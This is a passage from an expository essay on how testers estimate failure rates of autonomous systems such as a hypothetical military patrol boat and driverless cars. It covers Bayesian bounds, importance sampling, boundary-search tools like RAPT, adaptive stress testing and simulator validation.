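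Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The engineers state only what they can justify, for instance that they are 90% confident the boat fails on no more than 1 patrol in 10,000. The method then considers every detailed opinion consistent with that statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the result for driverless cars. When n runs are all clean, the confidence that the failure rate is below p is at least

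θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the engineering goal (1 in 10,000 here) and θ is the prior confidence that the machine meets it. The least favourable opinion puts the good boats exactly at the goal and the bad ones barely above the claimed limit, where tests have most trouble telling them apart.

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 patrols, engineers need 2,995 patrols without a failure under the classical rule. If they begin 90% confident in the goal, they need about 830. If they begin 10% confident, they need about 5,700. Zhao and Salako's team found the same pattern for the claim that driverless cars kill no more often per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles. Their method requires 69 million if assessors are already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than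 human drivers, and 476 million if they are 10% confident.

Clean runs can never support a claim stricter than the original goal. By the same formula, a claim that the cars' fatality rate is below about 40% of the human rate takes roughly 190 million miles without a fatality, but 3.9 billion after a single fatality. The increase is so large because the good cars in the least favourable opinion are now almost perfect, and such cars would hardly ever have had that accident.

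An assessor who tries to be conservative can still reach an optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that an initial opinion that is pessimistic for one claim may not be for another, so assessors can't reuse the same one for every claim. A safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs recording only "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. For the patrol boat, testers should record whether it swerved unnecessarily or failed to detect a ship.

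Most of the difficulty lies in justifying the confidence testers have in a system before they test it. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testers who can run only a thousand hours of tests but want to expect a million hours without failure essentially have to believe the system will run that long before they start.

A more modest way to use prior confidence is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses airliners as its example. An airliner type might make a thousand test flights before certification and, if successful, tens of millions of flights in service. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and a clean record from those months then supports confidence in the next six. A navy could do the same with a few boats in quiet waters, although their record would mostly be evidence about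 performance in those conditions.

### Hard runs are not a sample of service

All of these results hold only if test patrols resemble service patrols in kind and frequency, and boundary tests deliberately break that condition. Failures in such tests can greatly overstate the failure rate in service, as they did for the flawed boat. Clean results can also mislead, because passing 1,000 staged runs at sea state 5 with 28 minutes of jamming doesn't show that the boat fails on fewer than 0.3% of patrols. This mismatch between test and service conditions is the main objection to boundary testing as evidence of reliability. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, calls crash rates from predefined scenarios unreliable for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing of software to be, at best, much more a debugging aid than a way to measure dependability.

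A system that passes tests in hard conditions may still fail in easier ones. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some identifiable stress became too great. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of driverless-car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who looked only at unusual situations would therefore miss most of the crashes. The finding doesn't show that ordinary driving is riskier per mile, because most driving is ordinary.

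Boundary tests can also direct repairs to the wrong faults. In a classic study of large IBM systems, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues (2025) put it at over 60%. Fixing fifty of these faults may improve reliability less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

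Whether staged tests find an important fault sooner than random ones depends on how often the situation that exposes it arises in service. Suppose the testers sort conditions into 100 kinds of situation and stage 100 runs of each, and the boat has one fault, which appears in only one kind. If that kind makes up 0.1% of service, 10,000 random patrols would include it only about 10 times, and staging is clearly better. If it makes up 20%, they would include it about 2,000 times, and staging is much worse. The comparison follows a model by Zhao and colleagues, who conclude that neither approach is always superior.

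### One situation at a time

The objection is correct about raw pass rates, but testers can still get a failure rate out of staged runs if they keep each situation's results separate and weight them by frequency. Statisticians call this stratification:

P(failure) = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Here fᵢ is the share of missions in which situation i arises and pᵢ is the chance of failure when it does.

Suppose the edge situation arises on 1 mission in 1,000, and the boat passes 300 staged runs of it without a failure. By the clean-run rule, it fails in that situation less than about 1% of the time. The edge can therefore cause a failure on at most

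0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 mission in 100,000. To get the same bound from random missions, testers would need about 300,000 of them, all clean. Around 300 of those would happen to include the edge situation, and they would provide all the evidence about it. Staging the runs skips the other 299,700.

The thousandfold reduction in missions applies to only one term of the sum. The 300 staged runs provide no evidence of the boat's reliability in other situations, which the 299,700 missions they replace would have provided. If the testers add 3,000 clean missions from all other situations, they can bound the total failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of which comes from the ordinary missions. To bring the total near 1 in 100,000, they would still need about 300,000 ordinary missions. Stratification helps most when evidence from ordinary missions is easy to gather, for instance if the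 boat already patrols every day in fair weather, or when a failure at the edge does much more harm than one elsewhere.

The estimate also depends on how often the edge situation arises. If it arises on 1 mission in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, its contribution could be ten times larger. Even good records leave some doubt about the frequency. If the situation came up 3 times in 3,000 recorded patrols, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 390. These records can come from crewed boats as well as autonomous ones. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) notes that simulation doesn't reduce the distance that vehicles must cover to reveal which rare events occur, but it lets ordinary crewed vehicles cover much of that distance.

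The staged runs must also represent the full range of cases in the situation being tested. "Sea state 5 with 28 minutes of jamming" includes waves from every direction and many arrangements of traffic. If waves come from behind in a tenth of those cases and the testers never staged one, the boat might fail in all of them, and the edge could contribute 1 failure in 10,000 missions instead of 1 in 100,000. Runs that a search algorithm chose because they looked dangerous aren't representative either, so testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate unless they correct for how the algorithm chose them.

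If engineers fix the faults that the staged runs uncover and repeat the same runs until the boat passes, they show only that it is free of the faults those runs can find, a problem known as the pesticide paradox. The 300 runs that support the bound should therefore be new ones, made after the last change to the software.

### Weighting every run

Sorting missions into a few situations is crude when sea state, jamming and traffic all vary continuously. Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual runs. Testers draw conditions from a distribution q that produces dangerous cases more often than the operational profile p does, then multiply each result by a weight that undoes the distortion:

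estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and I is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Take the flawed boat from before, which fails 70% of edge patrols and 3% of routine ones. The testers simulate 1,000 patrols, half of them at the edge. Each edge run has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each routine run a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. On average they will see 350 edge failures and 15 routine ones:

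(350 × 0.002 + 15 × 1.998) / 1,000 ≈ 3.07%

This is the boat's true failure rate in service, recovered from a campaign in which it failed more than a third of its runs.

Such methods are needed because plain simulation converges slowly. When failures are rare, the relative standard error of a failure rate p estimated from N runs is about 1/√(Np). Reducing it to 10% requires Np = 100, or about 100 failures. At 1 failure in 100,000 runs, that takes 10 million runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a road crash in any one time step between one in a million and one in a billion. At the lower figure, plain sampling would need 100 billion samples for the same precision.

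Suppose a better boat fails only at the edge, on 1% of edge patrols, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If half the simulated runs are at the edge, about 20,000 runs are enough for 10% precision, compared with 10 million under plain sampling. For the flawed boat, importance sampling made the estimate worse, because most of its failures happen on routine patrols and half the campaign's runs were at the edge. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 25% of the true rate, compared with 18% for plain sampling. The method works when testers oversample the conditions that produce most of the failures in service, which may not be the most severe ones.

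A bad guess about where failures lie can be dangerous as well as wasteful. If q almost never produces some ordinary condition, the estimate looks reassuringly low until a failure turns up there, and that failure then gets an enormous weight. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by drawing a fixed share α of runs from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the operational profile, so no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). They use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds at a stated confidence for a limited number of runs.

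The researchers tested importance sampling on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another. The starting conditions would have been safe with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, but the car could brake at only 3, and it failed in 0.845% of cases. Ten times as many runs brought the bound on the failure rate roughly ten times closer to that figure with importance sampling, compared with about three times closer with plain sampling. In the second, a small drone had to stay within a band of heights. After a million runs, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the plain one 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the learned danger zone missed some failures. Both systems had failure rates near 1%, about a thousand times higher than the 1 in 100,000 of the patrol-boat example.

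*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents an algorithm that shifts sampling towards failures in stages. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. Its advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer.

For driverless cars, Liu and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole streams of simulated traffic. Their program builds the traffic from recorded driving and makes dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more frequent. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), explains how the program chooses these manoeuvres. It multiplies how often human drivers make each manoeuvre by how likely the manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It estimates that likelihood using a model of a human driver in place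 of the car under test. This method is efficient if the car has trouble in the same situations as people, but it could fail to emphasise conditions that cause only a machine to fail, such as low sun on flat water that blinds a boat's camera.

### When nobody knows the frequencies

Importance sampling and stratification both need the operational profile. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) observes that the reference distribution required for classical importance sampling is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems. In war, the enemy can also change that distribution.

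Old evidence keeps some of its value when adverse situations become less frequent. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply conservative Bayesian inference to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving, where adverse situations fall from 14% to 9% of all situations. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no worse. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less.

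A move from peace to war usually makes the environment harder. In the 2020 analysis by Zhao and colleagues, the result depends on how confident assessors are that the new environment is no worse than the old. Suppose they are 90% confident that the boat met its engineering goal in peacetime, but at most 10% confident that war is no harder. If they can say nothing more in advance, the confidence that the method guarantees for a wartime claim is zero, however long the peacetime record.

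Boundary tests do better here, because the failure rate within a situation can stay the same when the frequency of the situation changes. The table shows the highest failure rate consistent with the results of two test campaigns, at 95% confidence. The first campaign is 3,000 failure-free patrols from the peacetime profile, about 3 of which would include the edge situation. The second adds 300 failure-free staged runs at the edge.

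| Share of patrols at the edge | 3,000 random patrols | 3,000 random patrols and 300 edge runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 2.6% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 32% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 63% | 1% |

The staged runs barely change the bound in peacetime, but they lower it from 32% to about half a percent if the enemy jams half of all patrols in rough weather. The owners don't have to predict how often that will happen, because they can publish a bound for each situation. A commander can then apply whatever frequencies the latest intelligence suggests, or assume the worst and use the highest bound. Testers can also recalculate the weights in simulated campaigns for a new profile without repeating any runs.

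This works only if jamming in war resembles the jamming in the tests, and only for situations that somebody thought to test. None of the 300 edge runs included false satellite signals, so the only safe upper limit on the boat's failure rate under such signals is 100%. If an enemy sends them on half of all patrols, the tests can't rule out that the boat will fail on all of those patrols.

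## How do testers find the edges?

Staging hundreds of runs in one situation is useful only if the testers have picked the right situation. Testing only at the declared limit, the obvious choice, can miss failures, because rough water and jamming together can make the patrol boat fail well inside that limit.

Performance can also change abruptly for reasons that are not in any specification. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that had to pass obstacles to reach a waypoint. The vehicle collided when one obstacle was in its original position. When the testers moved that obstacle slightly, the vehicle avoided it, estimated that the way round would use too much fuel, and went home.

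A pass in hard conditions also doesn't guarantee a pass in easier ones, so testers have to search for the edges. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports experiments on eight driverless-car autopilots, none of which was consistent enough to support that inference. A patrol boat that slows down only after 25 minutes of jamming, for example, might pass a test with 28 minutes of jamming and fail one with 20.

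### Searching in rounds

In an adaptive boundary search, testers use the results of each batch of simulations to choose the next batch. Suppose they have a simulator of the patrol boat with the navigation fault, but don't know about the fault. They want to find where the boat starts to fail more than 10% of its patrols, the failure rate of a sound boat near the declared limit.

Testers begin by running 100 simulated patrols at each combination of sea states 1, 3 and 5 with 0, 15 and 30 minutes of jamming. At seven of these nine combinations, the boat fails between 2 and 6 patrols. At the other two, sea states 3 and 5 with 30 minutes of jamming, it fails about 70.

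Next they fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the results at points nobody has simulated. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A simpler method compares the results at neighbouring points and gives each untested point a score:

score = (standard deviation of the neighbours' results) × (average distance to the neighbours)

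The score is high where neighbouring results disagree and where few runs are nearby. Sea state 4 with 22.5 minutes of jamming lies midway between four points with 3, 67, 6 and 71 failures, and the standard deviation of those counts is about 32. Sea state 2 with 7.5 minutes of jamming lies midway between points with 3, 2, 2 and 3 failures, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both points are equally far from their neighbours, so the first scores about 65 times as high.

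The testers add five points in the second round and three in the third, each time halving the gaps where the results change most. The table shows failures per 100 simulated patrols, with blanks where they ran nothing:

| Sea state | 0 min | 15 min | 18.75 min | 22.5 min | 26.25 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | | | | 3 |
| 2 | | | | 3 | | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | | 4 | 25 | 67 |
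| 4 | | | 9 | 58 | | |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 69 | | 71 |

The boat can handle its declared 30 minutes of jamming only up to sea state 2. At sea state 5, its performance drops somewhere between 15 and 18.75 minutes of jamming. The search that found these limits took 1,700 simulated patrols, while an even grid with the same spacing would have taken 4,500. Halving the spacing once more would add 300 patrols to the search and 4,000 to the grid.

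The testers saw 9 failures in 100 patrols at sea state 4 and 18.75 minutes, but the true failure rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%, so they should repeat the test at that point before they rely on the result.

A more serious weakness is that later rounds depend on the first. Suppose a software timer also makes the boat fail in a narrow patch around sea state 2 with 8 minutes of jamming. None of the 17 points would reveal it, and the scores would direct further runs elsewhere. Testers can reduce this risk by reserving some runs to spread evenly across the test conditions, but they can still miss a small enough patch.

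Finally, testers choose a few points for live trials. A pair on opposite sides of an edge is useful because the simulation predicts a different result for each. The two points should be far enough apart that small differences between the simulation and the real sea don't put both on the same side. For the patrol boat, the testers might choose two trials in sea state 4, one with 15 minutes of jamming and one with 26. They would need to run each several times, since even the flawed boat would pass the 26-minute trial about three times in ten.

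### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The best-documented tool of this kind is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed for military test ranges. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Test engineers list the conditions to vary and the ways to score a mission. RAPT then searches for sharp changes in the scores, sorts the runs by outcome, and pairs runs with similar conditions but different outcomes. It doesn't need access to the vehicle's source code.

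The developers checked the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, reports that on a function of three variables, the search needed 12,100 samples to cover 90% of the boundary, while evenly spread sampling needed 26,200. With two variables the search needed fewer than 1,000, so adding one variable increased the number of samples more than tenfold.

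The basic search also lost about 90% of its precision when Mullins added inputs that had no effect on the result, and it did no better than an even spread of tests. A version that estimates how much each input matters and scales the search accordingly lost only about 15%.

Mullins then used this version on a simulated underwater vehicle with 18 variables, including the tide, the positions of obstacles and the time window in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. The search and an even spread of samples were each allowed a million runs. The search put at least 50% more samples on the rarer kinds of boundary than the even spread did, but its samples were only about 10% closer to a boundary on average. This suggests that even a million runs are thinly spread across 18 variables.

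In one pair of runs, the main difference was the length of the transmission window. With a longer window, the vehicle failed its mission but stayed safe. With a shorter one, it left earlier to transmit, saved fuel and completed the mission, but then became trapped behind obstacles and crossed a forbidden area to get home. An engineer would be unlikely to guess that a communications deadline could have this effect. (The laboratory had deliberately given the vehicle poor decision-making so that there would be boundaries to find, so the study doesn't show how well RAPT would do on a mature system with few faults.)

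Randomness makes edges harder to find. In their 2019 work, Mullins and colleagues added ocean currents and navigation drift to the simulation and ran each of 40,000 scenarios ten times. Some scenarios succeeded on one run and failed on the next. In tests on artificial functions, the adaptive search's advantage shrank as the boundaries blurred. Once the blur covered almost the whole test space, the search was no better than spreading the tests evenly.

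One remedy is to record measurements as well as passes and failures. If the patrol boat clears another vessel by 51 metres in one run and 49 in the next, it passes the first and fails the second while doing almost the same thing. A change from 51 metres to 400 suggests that it chose a different manoeuvre, even though it passed both times.

In November 2017 the developers took RAPT to the Navy's test range at Keyport, in Washington state, where they could make at most 24 runs on the water. They chose five pairs from about 120,000 simulated runs. When they simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario, they found that most of the scenarios were closer to an edge than they had thought. On the water, the currents bore almost no relation to the forecasts, and the vehicle's speed differed from the simulation. Two of the pairs still matched the predictions closely, and a third showed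 the predicted change but followed a different route afterwards. The testers had to adjust the scenarios in the other two pairs before the runs in each pair fell on opposite sides of the edge.

### Other boundary searches, and what they cost

RAPT was hard for small test teams to use, so Wisnowski, Karl and Ahner adapted its published ideas into BEAST, an add-in for the commercial statistics package JMP. BEAST compares each run with its five nearest neighbours. If all five had the same outcome as the run, the run is probably not near a boundary. One different outcome makes it a medium-probability boundary point, and two or more make it a high-probability one. BEAST then proposes new runs halfway between neighbours with different outcomes, and some random variations nearby. In demonstrations on simple functions, the new points fell along the steep parts as intended, but this is weaker evidence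 than RAPT's comparisons with evenly spread points.

NASA's MARGInS tool uses similar methods for spacecraft and aircraft. *MARGInS* (Davies, Pressburger and colleagues, 2014) describes the tool's use on the system that pulls the Orion crew capsule away from a failing rocket. That work involved tens of thousands of simulated runs and hundreds of variables. Engineers traced an unexpected instability in thrust to a mixture of real physics and errors in the model, so an apparent edge may result from errors in the simulator.

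In another case, flight-control software occasionally produced an invalid number. Neither MARGInS nor a model checker, a program designed to examine every state the software can reach, could find the error on its own. Engineers solved the problem by using MARGInS to find flight conditions that led to the fault, then giving the model checker the inputs from the moment the fault first appeared.

The US Department of Defense names all three tools in its 2025 guidebook. The guidebook recommends boundary testing as an efficient way to map where a system is safe and effective, and to decide where to test the real machine. The drawbacks it lists are that testers need sufficiently representative models and have to pay to connect them to the statistical tools. RAPT's results suggest that the number of runs can also rise steeply with each variable.

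Some newer methods avoid this by handling only two variables. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) presents a method that locates a pass-fail boundary to any precision the user specifies. It relies on the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous quantity can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero. For example, if the boat reliably passes with no jamming and reliably fails with 30 minutes of it, five runs at successive midpoints can locate an edge to within a minute. On three test functions, EDGE needed fewer samples than adaptive sampling or grids.

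*Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* uses a technique from image processing for tracing outlines. Its search finds one collision and then follows the safety boundary from there. This could save many runs, but following one boundary may never lead to a separate patch of failures.

Testers can also search for events other than collisions. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looks for routes that force a vessel's software to adapt, and notes that most scenario-based testing has focused on collision avoidance.

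All these searches vary quantities that somebody has already listed. Testers can also ask a language model to propose scenarios that the engineers may have overlooked, such as a trawler that stops without warning to free a snagged net. But a plausible scenario doesn't show how likely the event is or where the boat's performance would change, so testers would still need to build it into the simulator and vary the details.

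### The most probable path to failure

Boundary searches usually vary the conditions that testers set before a run, while adaptive stress testing varies what happens during the run, such as gusts, sensor errors and other vessels' manoeuvres. Testers use it to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that probability matters because in many settings some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve at the last moment and cause an unavoidable crash.

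If the events at different times are independent, given the state of the simulation, the probability of a sequence is the product of their individual probabilities. It is easier to work with logarithms, so the search tries to maximise

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(xₜ | sₜ)

among sequences that end in failure. Here x is a disturbance, such as a gust, and s is the state of the simulation when it occurs. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using improbable disturbances.

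Suppose a ferry has a 1 in 10 million chance of swerving across the patrol boat's bow too late for any boat to respond. Suppose also that three moderate radar errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, would make the patrol boat turn the wrong way. The three radar errors have a combined probability of 1 in a million, so they are ten times as likely as the ferry's swerve. They are also more useful for engineers to know about, because engineers can work to prevent the wrong turn.

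Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They looked for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the same distances. They tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the results to the development team. They also searched for cases where the new system failed but its predecessor didn't. A navy could use this kind of comparison whenever the patrol boat's software is updated.

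Adaptive stress testing has since spread to ships, including autonomous electric ferries, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), which also describes a shift from finding any failure to finding varied ones. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues describe a program that steers several ships at once and tries to cause a collision with the ship under test. It loses points for abrupt changes of course, which keeps the other ships' behaviour plausible. The program observes only part of the simulation, so it uses a memory of earlier observations to choose its next move. After training, it worked on different traffic encounters.

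The method finds particular routes to failure, but it doesn't map the whole region where failures occur. It also doesn't give an overall failure rate, which requires something like importance sampling. Its results depend on the probabilities that engineers assign to events, and an enemy can change how likely those events are.

### Combinations, random variation and deliberate breakage

Testers can also choose runs without searching for an edge. In a combinatorial design, they make sure that every pair of values from different conditions appears together in at least one run. With ten conditions at five levels each, there are 45 pairs of conditions and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. Each run includes 45 of these, so testers need at least 25 runs, and in practice a few dozen, out of 9.8 million possible combinations.

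Such a design is good at finding faults that depend on two conditions, but it can miss those that need three. Any three conditions have 125 combinations of values, and a design with 40 runs can include at most 40 of them. It can also miss an edge between two levels, or record a chance pass where the boat usually fails. Davies and colleagues used software for estimating an aircraft's drag to compare a combinatorial design with a method that combined a learned model and an analysis of the code. After 25 tests, the combinatorial design had covered 16 cases and the other method 21.

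Domain randomization varies many conditions at random. Developers mainly use it to train AI models, but the Department of Defense also recommends it for testing. Testers can vary the environment, such as light and terrain, and the machine's properties, such as sensor noise. The department warns that the method can take a lot of computing power, and that testers need expertise to choose realistic ranges and avoid biased results. Random variation can turn up combinations that nobody would have thought to try, but it is poor at finding faults that appear in only a small share of conditions. If a fault appears in 1 in 10,000 conditions, 10,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it. And if developers trained the boat on the same random variations, good test results may be weak evidence of how it would perform in other conditions.

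In failure-path testing, testers deliberately break something and check whether the system recovers or fails in a controlled way. They might cut the patrol boat's data link during a turn, fill its memory, or feed it a position that suddenly jumps by ten kilometres. This can expose faults that rough water would not reveal. However, the Department of Defense cautions that mapping every path to failure is difficult in a complex system, and that the method can raise false alarms or miss faults whose effects don't appear immediately.

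### When a search finds nothing

A single failure in a good simulation shows that the simulated boat can fail, but a search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that such searches generally can't prove there are none. Yet under the definition of safety validation that Sitorus and colleagues adopt, a system can count as safe if a limited search finds no failure. By Mayo's severity requirement, such a result is weak evidence of safety unless the search would probably have found a failure had there been one.

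Let d be the probability that the search finds a certain kind of fault if the boat has it. If the search never raises false alarms, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of

1 / (1 − d)

in favour of the boat being free of that fault. With d at 90%, the ratio is 10, and someone who was 50% confident should become 91% confident. With d at 30%, the ratio is about 1.4 and confidence rises to only 59%. If the search can't find the fault at all, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 50%, even after a million runs.

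Testers can estimate d by planting faults. They make copies of the simulated boat, give each a known fault, and run the search on each with the same budget. The faults might include a position estimate that drifts too fast, radar data that arrives late, or an error in the correction for currents. Ideally, the engineers who plant the faults did not design the search, so that nobody tunes it to find those particular faults.

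Suppose the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults. The best estimate of d is 90%, but with only 20 faults, the true value could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. A cautious tester would therefore use a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 instead of 10, which raises confidence from 50% to 78%. Even if the search found all 20, the cautious ratio would be only about 7.

RAPT's known mathematical boundaries serve a similar purpose and show how misleading an unfinished search can be. On the three-variable function, Mullins's best search had covered less than 5% of the boundary after 3,000 samples, while an even spread of samples had covered little more than 1%.

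Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Engineers can plant only faults they can imagine, and these may be easier to find than those that survived development. Testers should therefore include faults found in earlier versions of the boat or in similar vessels, and report a separate detection rate for each kind of fault. They should repeat the check after major software changes, because a detection rate measured on the old version may not hold for the new one. This applies even when testers reuse the search program. Sitorus and colleagues found that a program trained against one version of a collision-avoidance system could be adapted to work against another, which saves training time.

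## When does a simulated result count as evidence about the real machine?

A boundary search finds the conditions in which a simulated boat fails. How well those results predict the real boat's failures depends on the simulator's accuracy, which tends to be lowest in the extreme conditions that testers most need to simulate. The patrol boat's owners can check a simulation of sea state 2 against hundreds of ordinary patrols. For sea state 5 with 28 minutes of jamming, they may have three live runs or none. Rough seas are also harder to model, because breaking waves push the hull in ways that equations for calm water leave out, and the model of the jamming is partly guesswork.

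Testers still have good reasons to simulate. They can make thousands of runs in the time one patrol takes, and a simulated collision with a ferry hurts no one. They can also replay identical waves for two versions of the software, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the software. Simulations in a secure building are also harder for an enemy to observe than sea trials, where a satellite or passing trawler can record how the boat reacts to jamming. The Department of Defense counts lower safety and security risks among the benefits of simulation, but tells testers to use it to complement live tests, not replace them.

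### Valid for a purpose and a range

DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024) defines three checks for US military simulations. In verification, engineers check that the program matches its designers' description and specifications. In validation, they determine how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. In accreditation, the responsible organisation or official certifies that it is acceptable for that use. Verification should catch a programmer's mistake such as entering wave heights in feet instead of metres. A correctly programmed wave model that leaves out breaking waves would pass verification, but it could fail validation for sea state 5 and still pass for sea state 2.

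The intended use includes the type of decision, the way testers will run the simulation and the kind of output they want. A simulator may therefore be good enough to suggest where to hold live trials but not to estimate a failure rate. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports a similar view among testers at driverless-car companies, who consider some simulators adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its perception or the timing of its hardware.

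The range of conditions matters as much as the purpose. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for the later stages of testing, bars accreditation of a simulation until engineers have validated it for the relevant region of the operational envelope. They may not validate a model with the data they used to build, fit or train it. They must also work out in advance how many live runs they need. Where they have no live data, they must present the simulated results with their limitations, and the missing data may prevent accreditation.

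The manual offers ways to proceed when live data are scarce. Engineers can validate parts of a model separately, compare the model with a more detailed one, or extrapolate from a well-established physical law. For the patrol boat, they could test a scale hull in a wave tank, record radar echoes from a cliff during a storm, and jam the navigation receiver in a shielded room. But the boat's fault shows up when rough water and jamming occur together, and three separate tests could miss it. The manual therefore also calls for checks on the connections between the parts.

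Models of the enemy raise a different problem. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a US simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Its analysts can't measure a signal that a rival has never transmitted, though they may know more about the rival's jammers than anyone else in the government.

### What a hidden error does to a pass

In the patrol boat's simulated boundary-condition run, a sound boat passes 90% of the time and a flawed one 30%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the boat being sound if the simulator is unbiased. Possible bias in the simulator makes a pass weaker evidence, and more runs can't reduce that bias.

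Suppose the testers do the edge run in a simulator and think there is a 20% chance that the simulator hides the fault. Its programmers may have given the simulated motion sensors too little drift, for example, in which case both kinds of boat pass 90% of the time. The probability that a flawed boat passes is now

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.42

and the likelihood ratio of a pass drops to 0.90 / 0.42, or about 2.1. One pass raises confidence from 50% to 68%, compared with 75% in a simulator known to be faithful.

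The loss grows with repetition, because the same error affects every run. If q is the probability that the simulator hides the fault, the likelihood ratio of n passes in a row is

1 / [q + (1 − q) × (1/3)ⁿ]

| Simulated passes in a row | Ratio, faithful simulator | Confidence | Ratio, 20% chance of hidden error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 3.5 | 78% |
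| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 5.0 | 83% |

The ratio can never exceed 1/q, which is 5 here, no matter how many simulated tests the system passes. One live pass at the edge would then triple the ratio to 15 and raise confidence to 94%. To reach 99% by simulation alone, the testers would have to believe in advance that the chance of such an error was about 1% or less.

A simulated failure loses much less of its value, because the suspected error makes flawed boats look good but doesn't change the results for sound ones. With the same 20% doubt, one failure lowers confidence from 50% to 15%, compared with 12.5% in a faithful simulator. If the testers suspected that the simulated waves were too violent, they would have more reason to doubt the failures.

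### How much of the boat is real?

Engineers can reduce the chance of hidden errors by replacing parts of the simulation with parts of the real machine. In a software-in-the-loop run, the boat's actual control software runs on an ordinary computer and receives data from simulated sensors. The Department of Defense recommends using the exact software where practical, since a simplified stand-in may not contain the same faults. It also prefers government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests.

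Using the real software can make simulation much slower. The department warns that some autonomy software works properly only in real time. If each one-hour patrol took an hour to simulate instead of a second, the earlier campaign of three billion patrols would take over 340 years instead of 35 days.

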